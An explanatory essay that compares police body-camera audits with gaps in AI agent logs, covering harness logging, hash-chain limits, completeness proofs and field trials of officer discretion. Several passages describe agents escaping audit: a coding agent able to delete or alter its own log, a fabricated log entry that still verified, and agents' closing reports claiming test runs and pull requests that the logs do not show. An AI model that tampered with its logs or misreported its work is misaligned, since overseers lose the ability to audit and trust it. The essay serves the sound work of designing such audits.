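# What police body-camera audits imply for gaps in the logs of AI agents

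## How body cameras and AI agent logs come to have gaps

A police body camera is a small, battery-powered camera that an officer wears on the torso to record encounters with the public. An AI agent is a system in which a language model picks actions, such as sending an email or running a program, and ordinary software carries them out. When something has gone wrong, other people consult the officer's footage or the agent's log of messages and actions. Either record can have gaps, and the party under scrutiny often influences where they fall. An officer usually decides when the camera records, and the software that runs an agent usually writes the only account of what the agent did.

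Police auditors measure missing footage mainly by comparing video with records from other systems. The same methods might find missing entries in agent logs, but that depends partly on whether the gaps arise in the same way.

### From standby to deletion

A body camera spends most of a shift in standby, filming but saving nothing until the officer presses the record button, a step that police policies call activation. The camera then also saves a short stretch of video from just before activation, known as the pre-event buffer.

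Police body cameras usually keep a buffer of the thirty seconds before an officer starts recording. Victoria Police, an Australian force, uses this length, according to *Managing Body-Worn Cameras* (2022), an audit by the state's auditor-general (VAGO). Thirty seconds is also the default on cameras made by Axon, which police in Washington, D.C. wear. The Washington force lengthened its buffer to two minutes in May 2017, according to the D.C. Office of Police Complaints' *Enabling Sound During the Pre-Event Buffer on Body-Worn Cameras*. In most departments the buffer has no sound. The hardware can record it, and the Washington complaints board has urged the force to turn it on. Without sound, an officer who activates the camera late in a fast-moving incident saves video of how it began but not what was said. A separate Axon feature, Video Recall, preserves all the sound and video from the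 time when the camera was on but not recording.

The camera records until the officer stops it. The officer later docks it to charge, and the dock uploads the footage to a central store. The officer also assigns each file a category, which determines how long the system keeps it. Victoria Police has fifteen categories. State law requires the force to delete footage it is unlikely to need for a permitted purpose, such as investigating an offence or a complaint, so most recordings are normally deleted. The system keeps the metadata (data about a recording), so Victoria Police can still tell which officer filmed a deleted video, when, and where.

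Footage can go missing at any of these steps, or before them. An officer may not have a camera. Recruits on training placements in Victoria went without one until recently because the force had too few software licences. Officers who have cameras may leave them at the station or switch them off. On patrol, they may never start recording, start late, stop early or mute the sound.

A camera malfunction can look much like an officer's choice not to record. The New York courts' *Device Audit Trail* (2023), an exhibit to a published opinion, lists the power and button events that one Axon camera stored. According to a note on it, repeated presses of the record button with no recording afterwards could point to a malfunction. Without that list, an investigator would see only that there was no video.

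Gaps can also arise after the shift. If nobody docks a camera, its footage isn't uploaded. Investigators may not find footage with the wrong label, and footage in the wrong category can be deleted sooner. VAGO found that only 51 per cent of Victoria's files carried a dispatch ID, which links a recording to the emergency call centre's record of the job. System administrators in Victoria can also delete files manually. They told the auditors that they had never approved such a deletion, and the logs VAGO sampled were consistent with this.

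### How an agent's log comes into being

A language model on its own only produces text. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how it becomes an agent. The model writes text in a prescribed format that names a tool and its arguments. A separate program, the harness, executes the action and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, while the harness runs somewhere else, often on the user's machine.

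Every message and result passes through the harness, so it is the convenient place to write the log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging each step among a harness's ordinary jobs, along with dispatching tool calls. This convenience has led developers to rely on the harness alone. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the log.

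A single email shows the sequence. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a teaching example in which a firm's agent sends a document to someone outside the firm:

1. A person approves the email in advance. The firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, logs that approval at 10:02:11, together with the recipient and a hash of the attachment. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
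2. The model's reply names the tool `send_email`, the recipient and the attachment.
3. The harness reads the reply and runs the tool.
4. An entry goes into the agent log, stamped 10:02:14. It holds a transaction identifier, the agent's version, the user on whose behalf it acted, the tool, the recipient, the attachment's hash and a reference to the approval.
5. The firm's mail gateway, the server through which all outgoing email must pass, logs the delivery at 10:02:15.
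6. The harness reports the result back to the model.

Sending the email does not depend on step 4, so the email would go out even if the harness had no code to write the log entry.

### Pairing the failures

Selective logging means recording some actions or sessions and not others, whether because of the system's design, its settings, a fault or someone's choice. Most forms of it closely resemble a type of body-camera failure.

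| Camera failure | Nearest failure in an agent log |
|---|---|
| No camera issued | Tool not instrumented: the harness runs it but has no code to log it |
| Camera not worn | None |
| Camera powered off | Logging switched off by a setting |
| Never activated | Entries sampled out: the system keeps only a share of actions or sessions, usually to save storage |
| Started late | None in ordinary use |
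| Stopped early | The harness crashes before it writes the last entries |
| Sound muted | The entry names the action but omits its details |
| Not uploaded | A fault drops entries on the way to the log store |
| Mislabelled | The entry lacks the identifier that ties it to other records |
| Deleted | Log not retained |
| Footage edited | Entries altered |

A muted camera records the scene but not what people said. Zhao points out that a current internet standards draft on agent identity allows a similar gap, because its minimum audit fields include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and show that an agent sent an email, but not to whom.

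Other pairs of gaps have the same effect but different causes. An officer who does not activate the camera has seen at least the start of the incident, so the missing footage may well differ from the footage that exists. A rule that keeps one agent session in ten at random selects sessions regardless of what happened in them. Random sampling loses more records, but an auditor can generalise from the sample to all sessions, which is not safe with footage that officers selected. This advantage disappears if someone configures the rule to favour certain sessions.

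Faults are harder to notice in a log than in a camera. The Axon camera's button presses left a trace on the device. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection, though nobody intended to hide them. Dai and colleagues observe that every entry in such a record is true and that nothing in it indicates a gap.

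Two of the camera failures have no real counterpart in agent logs. An officer can leave a camera in a locker and still go on patrol, whereas an agent cannot call a tool without its harness. A harness also normally starts its log with the first message of a session, so no one has to start recording by hand at each encounter and risk doing it late. But agent logs have no pre-event buffer either, so if logging is off when something goes wrong, the preceding half-minute of activity cannot be recovered.

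However, the harness does not record everything an agent does. If a coding agent wrote and ran a script that sent a hundred emails, the log would hold only one entry, for the command that started the script.

Agents raise two further difficulties that police auditors seldom face. The first is fabrication, which Dai and colleagues list alongside omission and rewriting as ways a record can be wrong. Fabricating an event takes one line of text in a log but much more work in video. The second is the lack of a witness. An investigator with no footage can still interview the officer, but a model, as Gunsilius and colleagues note, keeps no memory from one conversation to the next. If questioned after the session, it can only interpret whatever record it is given.

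### Logged, monitored, retained

Failing to record an action, failing to review the entry, and failing to keep it are separate problems. They are easy to confuse because any of them can leave an investigator with nothing.

Victoria Police is a clear example of an organisation that keeps records but does not read them. Its storage system automatically logs every access, change and deletion, and even administrators cannot alter those logs. But the force did not review them regularly. It told the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) that it reviewed them only when an exception arose and that no exception had yet warranted a review. It did not explain what would count as an exception. VAGO recommended a policy of regular review, which the force did not accept.

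Gaps also appear when a record is made and then lost. In Zhao's example, a storage migration destroys an hour of the authorization server's log, including any proof that a person approved a particular email. Zhao does not call this a violation of the approval policy, because someone may have approved the email. The lost log counts as a separate record-keeping failure.

Even diligent monitoring of records cannot reveal events that were never recorded. Supervisors in Victoria review a sample of their officers' footage each month, which can reveal a late start or a wrong category but not an incident that nobody filmed. The force's dashboard, introduced in October 2021, summarises how officers use their cameras but does not show whether they activated them at every incident that required it. Similarly, software that scans an agent log for suspicious actions can flag only actions that reached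 the log.

### Who decides what the record contains

Discretion here means a person's or organisation's freedom to decide what to record, whether a rule grants it or weak enforcement allows it. With body cameras, the officer most obviously has this discretion. Murphy, in *Is It Recording?*, compared the activation policies of the ten largest metropolitan police departments in the United States and found that they varied a good deal. Some required officers to record most encounters with civilians, and others left more to the officer's judgement, though the trend was towards less discretion.

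In December 2020, Victoria Police changed the guiding principle of its activation rules from "should" to "must". Officers told VAGO that in practice they recorded everything unless there was an obvious reason not to. But they still had discretion, because the force had no consistent way of checking compliance. When VAGO tested a single month, March 2021, it still found required recordings missing.

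Departments also have discretion, and they use it earlier. They decide who gets a camera, how long the buffer runs and whether it includes sound, how long to keep footage (within legal limits), and whether anyone checks.

With agents, most of the discretion is at this organisational level. The harness developer decides which tools write log entries and what those entries contain; the gap in SWE-agent's records comes from its code. The deploying organisation chooses the settings, the sampling rate and the retention period. The customer may also have some discretion, particularly when the harness runs on the customer's computer and the log is a file the customer can delete. More rarely, the agent has some. A coding agent can read and write files and run programs, so if its permissions cover the log's location, it can change or delete the log.

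A police officer decides on the spot whether to activate the camera, even though the footage may call that officer's own conduct into question. With AI agents, what happens to a log entry usually depends on code and settings that somebody fixed long before the action. That makes concealment in the moment less likely, but it doesn't make the record neutral, since the developer and the deploying organisation may both be held responsible for what the agent does. Zhao therefore treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party.

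The law limits this discretion only slightly. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", starting in December 2027 for one group of uses and August 2028 for certain products. Zhao observes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

### Integrity and completeness

A record has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. Vendors often offer evidence of integrity when a buyer wants completeness, and Zhao's example shows why that evidence is not enough.

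The firm gives an auditor its agent's log for March. The log is signed and hash-chained, meaning each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before so that later edits show. The signature and the chain are both valid. The log contains three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which the agent does not control, has four from the same account.

The chain worked as designed, but it protects only the entries that exist, so every link stays intact when an email is never logged. Even existing entries are only partly protected, because a party that holds the whole chain can rewrite it from the start unless an outsider has kept a copy of an earlier fingerprint. Body-camera systems have the same limit. Victoria's unalterable audit logs protect stored footage but do not cover encounters that no officer filmed. Formal proof can settle whether any check limited to a party's own records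 could show that those records are complete.

The fourth email doesn't prove by itself that the agent's log is at fault, either. The agent may have sent it by a route that the harness does not log, or a fault may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the same account, in which case the email doesn't belong in the agent's log. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs one more fact, such as a gateway field that identifies which program sent the message.

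## What a record kept by its own subject can prove

No check limited to a party's own records can show that those records are complete. Zhao proves this for AI agents with a short argument from a few assumptions, and the argument applies equally well to body cameras. The proof also shows that auditors can disprove a claim with one well-documented action, but to prove it true they need records that would have revealed any violation.

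### Three verdicts

The firm in Zhao's example states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor cannot test that statement because it doesn't specify a policy, period or set of records. Zhao's version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, the authorization server must issue a grant for each such email, which is a permission specifying the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

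The new claim is narrower, since it ignores emails without attachments. But an auditor can check it against the agent log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries, and reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing grant, the record that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
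- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every email in scope, and every one complied.
- **Undecidable:** anything else. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the matter.

An undecidable verdict means that the log is not enough to settle a claim, and it does not imply wrongdoing. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had already used this verdict for single actions in *Auditable Agents*. They showed that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide compliance from the log, however many entries it has. Zhao applies the same verdict to claims about many actions, where whole entries may be missing as well as fields.

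### Same records, different worlds

The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may leave actions out but never invents one. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it left. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

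Lemma 1 concerns two worlds that leave the auditor with identical records. If the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. Suppose the agent log lists two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent nothing else, or it may also have sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the log sees the same two entries either way, and so must reach the same verdict however carefully they read it. "Supported" would be wrong if the third email exists, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't.

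Corollary 1 turns this into a general limit. Suppose that, in a world where the claim is true, the audited party also takes one violating action and leaves it out of its log. If the independent records the auditor reads don't change either, the claim is now false but the evidence is the same, so Lemma 1 applies. If this could happen in every world where the claim is true, a sound rule never returns "supported". It always could when the auditor reads only the party's own records.

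Police footage has the same limit. A department's videos alone cannot support a claim that its officers film every use of force, because the videos could be identical whether or not there was another use of force that nobody filmed.

The same reasoning applies to approvals (Corollary 2). If the only evidence of an approval is an entry written by the agent's own chat interface, the records would look the same even if no person had approved anything.

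Contradicting a claim is easier, as Proposition 1 shows. In Zhao's example, the agent emailed a document to a press address on 6 March after a user apparently clicked "confirm" in the chat interface. The gateway logged the delivery, and the agent's own log shows that the agent sent the email. The server's log contains no grant covering the email, and Zhao assumes that this log is complete for the period when the server could have issued one. Under the model's assumptions, the email really went out without a grant, so it broke P-7 in every world that fits these records. The claim about March is therefore false, whatever else is missing. The records show that the approval P-7 requires did not exist, though the user may still have intended to send the document.

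The corollaries set out what support requires, without guaranteeing it. Having a gateway log is not enough if emails can leave by another route.

### What a valid hash chain leaves open

Corollary 3 extends the limit to signatures, hash chains and checkpoints (copies of a log's latest fingerprint that an outsider holds). An unlogged action changes none of them, so they all still verify.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents in biology, points out that the opening part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Someone who deletes the last hundred entries therefore leaves what looks like the log of a shorter session. An outsider can detect the deletion by keeping a checkpoint with the final fingerprint and the number of entries. But if the harness never wrote those hundred entries, the checkpoint would match the shorter log, and the outsider could not tell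 that anything was missing.

Some developers of tamper-evident logs acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal, and *AuditWeave* (2026) assumes that whoever captures events records them honestly.

Two designs may seem to escape the corollary. In *HANSARD* (2026), separate software witnesses observe an agent's model calls, tool calls and other steps, and number the entries for each channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the component that decides whether an agent may act gives permission only after the record of that decision is safely stored.

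Neither numbering entries nor withholding permission is a counterexample. A party that numbers its own entries can leave out an action and number the rest consecutively. Numbering helps when someone outside the party's control does it, which makes that outsider an independent writer in Zhao's sense. Withholding permission removes the corollary's premise, because a violating action can no longer occur without adding to the record. Both designs still need every action to pass through the component that records it. *HANSARD* lists channels without a witness as a remaining assumption.

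*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) states that an action "must not be able to take effect without being logged". Telling the agent to log its own actions does not meet this requirement, because a bug or a compromised operator could skip the entry.

### The fourth email

These results explain the verdict on the fourth email in Zhao's example, which appears in the gateway's log but not among the three in the agent's signed log. The authorization server has no grant for it either, so it resembles the press email, and a reader might reach the same verdict on both.

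There is no proof that the agent sent the fourth email. The agent's log attributed the press email to the agent, but the fourth email has only an account name, and a person could also have used that account. The three explanations that Zhao leaves open have different consequences. The table assumes that the server's grant log is complete.

| Who sent the fourth email, and how | "Every email the agent sent had a grant" | "The log contains every email the agent sent" |
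|---|---|---|
| The agent, by a route the harness does not log | False | False |
| The agent, by the usual route, but the log lost the entry | False | False |
| A person using the same account | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The auditor only needs to establish whether the agent or a person sent the fourth email, and cannot rule on it until then. Whether the agent bypassed the log or the log lost the entry matters a great deal for repairs, but it doesn't affect either verdict.

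If the agent had had permission to send this email, the middle column would change but the last one would not. The approval claim would stand, but the logging claim would still be false because the log lacked the email. A missing entry therefore doesn't establish misconduct, and an audit should report the two separately.

The press email already contradicts the approval claim for March. Even without that email, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant before calling the claim supported. Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment.

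### Occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors have long distinguished two properties that an agent log could lack, occurrence and completeness. International Standard on Auditing 315 defines both, and the Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020) reproduces the definitions. Occurrence means that the transactions in the accounts happened and belong to the business, and completeness means that the accounts include every transaction they should.

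Occurrence and completeness need tests that run in opposite directions. The Australian audit standard-setter, AUASB, explains in *Application and Other Explanatory Material* that an auditor testing occurrence may select items from the accounts and look for evidence to support them. An auditor testing completeness may instead select items that should be in the accounts and check whether they are.

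IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish standard on audit evidence, uses a company's debts to its suppliers as an example. Examining the recorded debts can reveal that the company has overstated them, but it is not a relevant test for understatement. To test for understatement, the auditor can look at later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and goods that arrived without a matching entry.

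Auditors sometimes test in the wrong direction. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, describes auditors who checked recorded trade creditors against invoices when they should have looked for creditors missing from the books.

Sampling log entries to find omissions makes the same mistake, because an unlogged action can't be selected, however large the sample. An auditor who looked at the gateway for the three emails in the agent's log would find all of them. The auditor could find the missing entry by checking the gateway's four deliveries against the log. Similarly, someone who watched every video a police force holds would still not know how many incidents went unfilmed.

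Zhao assumes that the audited party invents no actions. That takes for granted that the recorded actions occurred, but leaves open whether the record is complete. Zhao recommends reconciliation, matching the two records in both directions, because it tests both occurrence and completeness.

### Which actions are missing

An auditor who knows how many actions are missing from a log may still be badly misled about the rest. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of which break a rule, and the log omits 50 of the 1,000.

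Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are violations, and its log is missing 50 of the actions. The log is 95 per cent complete whichever actions are missing, but its violation rate depends on which ones they are. If the losses are random, about one of the missing actions will be a violation, and the log will contain 19 violations among 950 actions, or 2.0 per cent, which is the true rate. If 16 of the missing actions are violations, the log will contain only 4 among 950, or 0.4 per cent, about a fifth of the true rate.

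An auditor who found those 4 violations, and knew only that 50 actions were missing, could say only that the true number was between 4 and 54, or 0.4 to 5.4 per cent of all actions. A more complete log would not necessarily help. If the 20 violations were the only missing actions, the log would be 98 per cent complete and show no violations.

Losses from a record can be selective even if nobody conceals anything. If a harness logs each script as one command and the agent breaks the rule more often in scripts than elsewhere, the log will understate how often the agent breaks it, even though the code treats every script alike. The equivalent worry with body cameras is that officers are less likely to be recording during the encounters that later matter most.

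Statistical estimates of what is missing may not reveal this kind of loss. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated losses to test a method that compares several incomplete logs. When losses were random, the method's 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions about 95 per cent of the time. When Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that one of the logs could not record, the interval contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time. It was barely wider than before, so a reader could not have told from the output that the estimate had become unreliable.

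### If the assumptions fail

Zhao's model makes the auditor's task easier by assuming that the audited party never fabricates and that independent writers never err. Relaxing either assumption adds possible worlds. The corollaries would still hold, because their proofs need only two worlds with the same records, and those two still exist. Proposition 1 might not, because it has to be true in every world that fits the records, including the added ones.

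The agent's own log ties the delivery of the press email to the agent. If the team could invent entries, it might have added that one to blame the agent for an email that a person sent. The incriminating entry would still be strong evidence, because parties seldom invent evidence against themselves, but it would no longer be proof. A gateway that identified the sending program would provide that proof without relying on the agent's log.

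Fabrication is a bigger problem for claims that something was done, such as "the agent ran the tests before every release". One log entry is enough to show that a test run took place if the party keeping the log never invents entries, but if it can invent them, the entry needs outside confirmation too.

How realistic the assumption is depends on who wrote the record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of their actions. One report stated that all tests passed, although the log contained no test run. Another announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code) that no logged command had created. The researchers do not treat these claims as pure inventions, since the model may have been describing a state it "believed" it had reached, but an auditor is left with much the same problem, a report that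 the log does not support.

A harness normally writes log entries as it carries out tool calls, so its log deserves more trust than the model's summary. But the log can still be falsified. Dai and colleagues made a harness add a sentence the model never produced, and the log's hash chain still verified.

Reconciliation can expose a logged email that was never sent, because the gateway will have no matching delivery. It cannot expose invented actions of kinds that never pass through the gateway, such as edits to a local file. Forged entries can also make statistical estimates unreliable. When Theodoro forged one line in twenty in all three logs, the interval never contained the true number of actions.

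An independent writer's errors can hide a real violation or create the appearance of one. If the gateway fails to log a delivery that is also missing from the agent log, the auditor will miss the violation and may wrongly call the claim supported. If the authorization server loses a grant, a properly approved email looks like a violation, which is why Proposition 1 requires a complete grant log. The auditor can't confirm that the server's log is complete from that log alone, for the same reason as with the agent's. But the server has less of a stake in the outcome, so its losses are probably less likely to depend on whether an email broke the rules.

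An accurate gateway can still miss actions that go around it. In another of Theodoro's simulations, the gateway numbered every action it handled, and the auditor used those numbers to estimate an interval for the total number of actions. When every action went through the gateway and losses were random, the interval contained the true total 94 per cent of the time. When one action in twenty went around the gateway, it did so only 0.2 per cent of the time.

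Collusion is simpler to analyse. If the gateway's administrators would delete an entry at the agent team's request, the gateway is part of the audited party, so its log is not independent and Corollary 1 applies to whatever independent records remain. Audit standards treat independence as a matter of degree. IAASA tells auditors to consider whether a company's relationship with an outside source lets it influence that source, and AUASB warns that confirmations from related parties may be less reliable.

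Zhao's own example has this weakness. The firm's IT department exports the gateway log and its identity team exports the grant log. Both groups are independent of the team that runs the agent, which may be enough for an internal audit. But the firm made the claim about approvals, and it employs all three groups. A customer who doubts the firm as a whole should treat all three logs as the firm's own records unless an outside company runs the mail service or the authorization server.

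## Experiments and field data on officers who choose when to record

Researchers have been able to check whether gaps in police camera footage depend on what happened during the encounter. Metadata shows when a camera was recording, dispatch and arrest records show what the officer was doing at the time, and several trials randomly assigned who wore a camera. This research provides evidence on whether officers behave differently when they choose when to record, and on which encounters they leave out.

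### Ten trials

*Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) analysed ten trials involving 2,122 patrol officers in eight police departments. Each week the researchers randomly chose which shifts would have cameras. On camera shifts, officers had to record every encounter with the public from the moment they left their vehicle, and tell people they were being recorded. The few exceptions included serious sexual offences and meetings with informants. On control shifts, officers were not supposed to wear cameras.

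Over 4,915 shifts, cameras had no average effect on how often officers used force per arrest. The difference between camera and control shifts was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. But the effect varied between sites by more than chance would easily explain, with force higher on camera shifts in some places and lower in others.

Some departments had also kept to the protocol much better than others, so Ariel and colleagues grouped the sites by compliance. They relied on camera metadata and on statements from several departments that officers were deciding for themselves when to record. In the metadata, they counted a control shift as a breach if it had a minute or more of footage. They also counted a camera shift with no footage as a breach, because an officer on patrol would almost certainly have met someone.

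An officer who filmed one encounter and skipped the next nine would have passed this test, so high compliance doesn't show that officers filmed everything they should have. Metadata also played a smaller part in sorting the sites than one might expect. For three of the four sites where the protocol failed on both kinds of shift, the only evidence that Ariel and colleagues list is each department's own announcement. Those three sites had 1,527 of the 2,122 officers.

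| When officers used discretion | Sites | Officers | Standardised difference in force (95% interval) | Change in rate of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (high compliance) | 3 | 160 | −0.35 (−0.61 to −0.08) | 37% lower |
| On camera shifts only | 3 | 315 | 0.39 (0.14 to 0.65) | 71% higher |
| On all shifts | 4 | 1,647 | 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.15) | No effect |

The paper's abstract misprints the number of sites in the middle group as four. The null result in the last row is unsurprising, because when officers use cameras as they please on both kinds of shift, there is little difference between the shifts to measure. Ariel and colleagues concluded from the other two rows that cameras can reduce force, but only if officers give up some choice over when to record.

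### Did discretion cause the difference?

Cameras were assigned to shifts at random, so comparing camera shifts with control shifts within one department is fair. Comparing compliant departments with the rest is much less fair, because compliance was not random. A department that can make its officers follow a strict recording rule may also supervise them closely in other ways, and cameras may work better there for that reason.

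The high-compliance group is also small. Two of its three sites had 23 and 22 officers. Officers at the third made about four-fifths of the group's arrests, so its results depend heavily on that one site.

The rise in force at the other three sites is harder to explain. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers switched on their cameras when an encounter was already escalating. This would explain why recorded encounters involve more force than unrecorded ones, but not why camera shifts had more force than control shifts, because the trials counted force whether or not anyone filmed it. The difference between shifts must have arisen because having the camera changed what officers or the public did, or what officers reported.

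Ariel and colleagues suggest a second possible explanation. Someone who sees an officer switch on a camera during an argument may become more aggressive, and the officer may respond with force. Totals for whole shifts cannot show whether this happened.

Another possibility is that officers reported more of the force they used. The data came from officers' own reports, and Ariel and colleagues assumed that under-reporting would be about the same on both kinds of shift. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) doubted this in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a review of 30 studies, because they thought officers wearing a camera might report more force, especially minor force. Fuller reporting could account for part of the 71 per cent rise, but it would have made the 37 per cent fall at the strict sites look smaller than it was.

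Fewer arrests would also raise the rate of force per arrest. But if the amount of force had stayed the same, arrests would have had to fall by about 40 per cent to produce the whole rise.

The strict protocol included a spoken warning as well as continuous recording, so the warning may explain part of the effect. A later randomised trial tested a related idea by putting a conspicuous "VIDEO & AUDIO" sticker on officers' cameras. According to Police1, a news site for police, the results challenged the assumption that making cameras more visible reduces force further. But a sticker is easier to miss than a spoken warning, so it is still unclear whether the warning contributed.

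Lum and colleagues had a more basic complaint, that Ariel's team published too little about the ten anonymous sites. The reviewers often couldn't tell where or when a trial took place or how the department had introduced its cameras.

Their own review found a similar pattern to the ten trials, but the evidence was weaker. Across 26 studies that measured force, cameras reduced it by an average of 6.8 per cent, with an interval from a 19.5 per cent fall to a 7.9 per cent rise. Force was 15.8 per cent lower with cameras in the twelve studies where policy gave officers little or no discretion, and 22.1 per cent higher in the eight where it gave them the most. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, but the trend across levels of discretion was statistically significant.

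The contrast was clearer when the reviewers grouped the studies by how closely officers had followed instructions. Force fell by 29.2 per cent in the five studies with high compliance (interval 6.5 to 46.4 per cent) and rose by 20.1 per cent in the ten with low compliance, though the interval for that increase just includes zero.

This is not independent confirmation, because Ariel's ten sites are among the 26 studies. When Lum and colleagues excluded those sites, the overall average became a 12.8 per cent reduction, still not significant, but their comparisons by discretion and compliance include the ten sites. The evidence gives some reason to think that cameras restrain officers less when officers control them. The stronger claim, that giving officers discretion makes cameras increase force, depends heavily on three anonymous sites.

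### Being assigned a camera and using it

Most trials compare officers who have cameras with officers who don't, which mixes the effect of wearing a camera with the effect of recording. In *A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation*, Huff, Katz and Hedberg (2020) tried to separate the two effects in a trial of 436 officers in Phoenix, Arizona.

According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates evaluations of crime programmes, the researchers asked 144 randomly chosen officers to wear a camera, and 47 agreed. In a second phase, they required 35 officers, chosen at random from those who had not volunteered, to wear one. For the next 18 months the researchers tracked incidents involving these officers and a comparison group without cameras. The camera vendor's metadata showed which incidents officers had recorded. Reports of force came from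 supervisors, which is better than relying on the officers who had used it.

Comparing recorded incidents with unrecorded ones would have been misleading. If officers switch on the camera when they expect a fight, the recordings will contain more fights even if the camera has no effect. Huff and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable analysis based on camera assignment, which the officers did not fully control. Suppose that force occurs in 2.0 per cent of incidents without an assigned camera and 2.4 per cent of incidents with one, and that officers with cameras record 40 per cent of their incidents. The method attributes the whole gap of 0.4 percentage points to the recorded incidents, so it estimates that recording raised the chance of force in them by 1 percentage point.

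In the trial, recorded incidents were more likely to involve force and arrest, and less likely to lead to a complaint. The difference for arrests was small, at 1.4 per cent. Recorded incidents were also 5.5 per cent less likely to have been initiated by an officer.

These estimates are uncertain for several reasons. The method normally assumes that a camera has no effect while it is off, but officers might behave differently just because they are wearing one. Two-thirds of the officers asked to volunteer refused, so the volunteers were not a random group, although the analysis allowed for this. Being assigned a camera also had no detectable effect on arrests or complaints. In the simplest form of the method, the effect of recording is a scaled-up version of the effect of assignment, so if one is undetectable the other should be too. The results for arrests and complaints therefore probably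 depend on the rest of the statistical model as well as on the random assignment.

The result for force is in the same direction as the one from Ariel's three discretion sites. But no group in Phoenix had to record continuously, so the trial could not show what would have happened if officers had been given less choice.

### An attempt to randomise discretion

The missing experiment would randomly assign some officers to record all the time and others to decide for themselves when to record. Magaloni, Melo and Robles (2023), in *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers*, attempted something close to this in Rocinha, a favela of about 120,000 people in Rio de Janeiro. From December 2015, they randomly assigned some police units to record their whole shifts and others to record only when they dealt with the public. Officers disliked recording whole shifts, and efforts to make them comply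 failed. The researchers dropped that rule in July 2016, without enough data for a firm conclusion.

The trial did show that officers often failed to follow the recording rule. Every officer with a camera was supposed to record dealings with the public, yet officers recorded only about half of the incidents they registered. At the start of the study, they switched on about 40 per cent of the assigned cameras at least once in a shift. By August 2016, the figure was below 5 per cent.

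Cameras changed officers' behaviour even when the cameras were off. Officers registered 46 per cent fewer incidents on shifts with a camera than on shifts without one. Stop-and-searches and similar encounters fell by 39 per cent, which may have been welcome in a place where residents described officers slapping people and pulling their hair. But responses to calls from the operations centre fell by 43 per cent and to requests in the street by 60 per cent. Magaloni and colleagues argue that officers avoided encounters they would have had to record. If so, the assumption behind the Phoenix analysis did not hold in Rio.

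A second explanation, which matters more for an audit, is that some of the missing incidents may have taken place without anyone registering them. Officers compiled the incident register themselves, with each unit's leader reporting what the unit had done, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure unregistered incidents. The comparison leaves out any encounter that officers neither filmed nor registered, so the true share of encounters without footage was probably higher than half.

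Supervision made a large difference. For part of the study, the researchers also randomly assigned cameras to the unit's two supervisors. When a supervisor wore one, the chance of a shift registering any incident rose from about 1 per cent to 4 per cent. Written penalties had much less effect. In a survey, 80 per cent of officers knew of punishments for not using the cameras, but only 9 per cent had received a warning. Camera use rose in May 2016 after the force published a disciplinary procedure, then fell again because local supervisors did not report officers who ignored it.

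Magaloni and colleagues compared officers' camera use with their survey answers. The most worrying finding was that officers who said they had injured someone with a firearm on duty recorded less than their colleagues. One officer told the researchers, "Nobody is obligated to generate proof against themselves". Contrary to the researchers' expectations, officers who reported more armed confrontations recorded more. So did officers who faced more hostility from residents. These correlations, from roughly 250 survey responses, suggest that officers record when they think the footage will protect them, and that the officers whose conduct most needs checking may have the least footage. They do not show that anyone switched off a camera to hide misconduct.

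### Which encounters go unrecorded

In non-experimental studies, researchers usually take a list of events from the dispatch system and check which have video. In every city studied this way, some kinds of events were more likely to be recorded than others.

In *Activation of Body-Worn Cameras*, Lawrence, McClure and colleagues (2019) followed 40 officers in Anaheim, California, for their first six months with cameras in 2015. The officers were most likely to record violent crimes. The odds of recording other kinds of event were between 0.15 and 0.66 times as high. If officers had recorded 60 per cent of violent crimes, for instance, the rates for other kinds of event would have been roughly 18 to 50 per cent.

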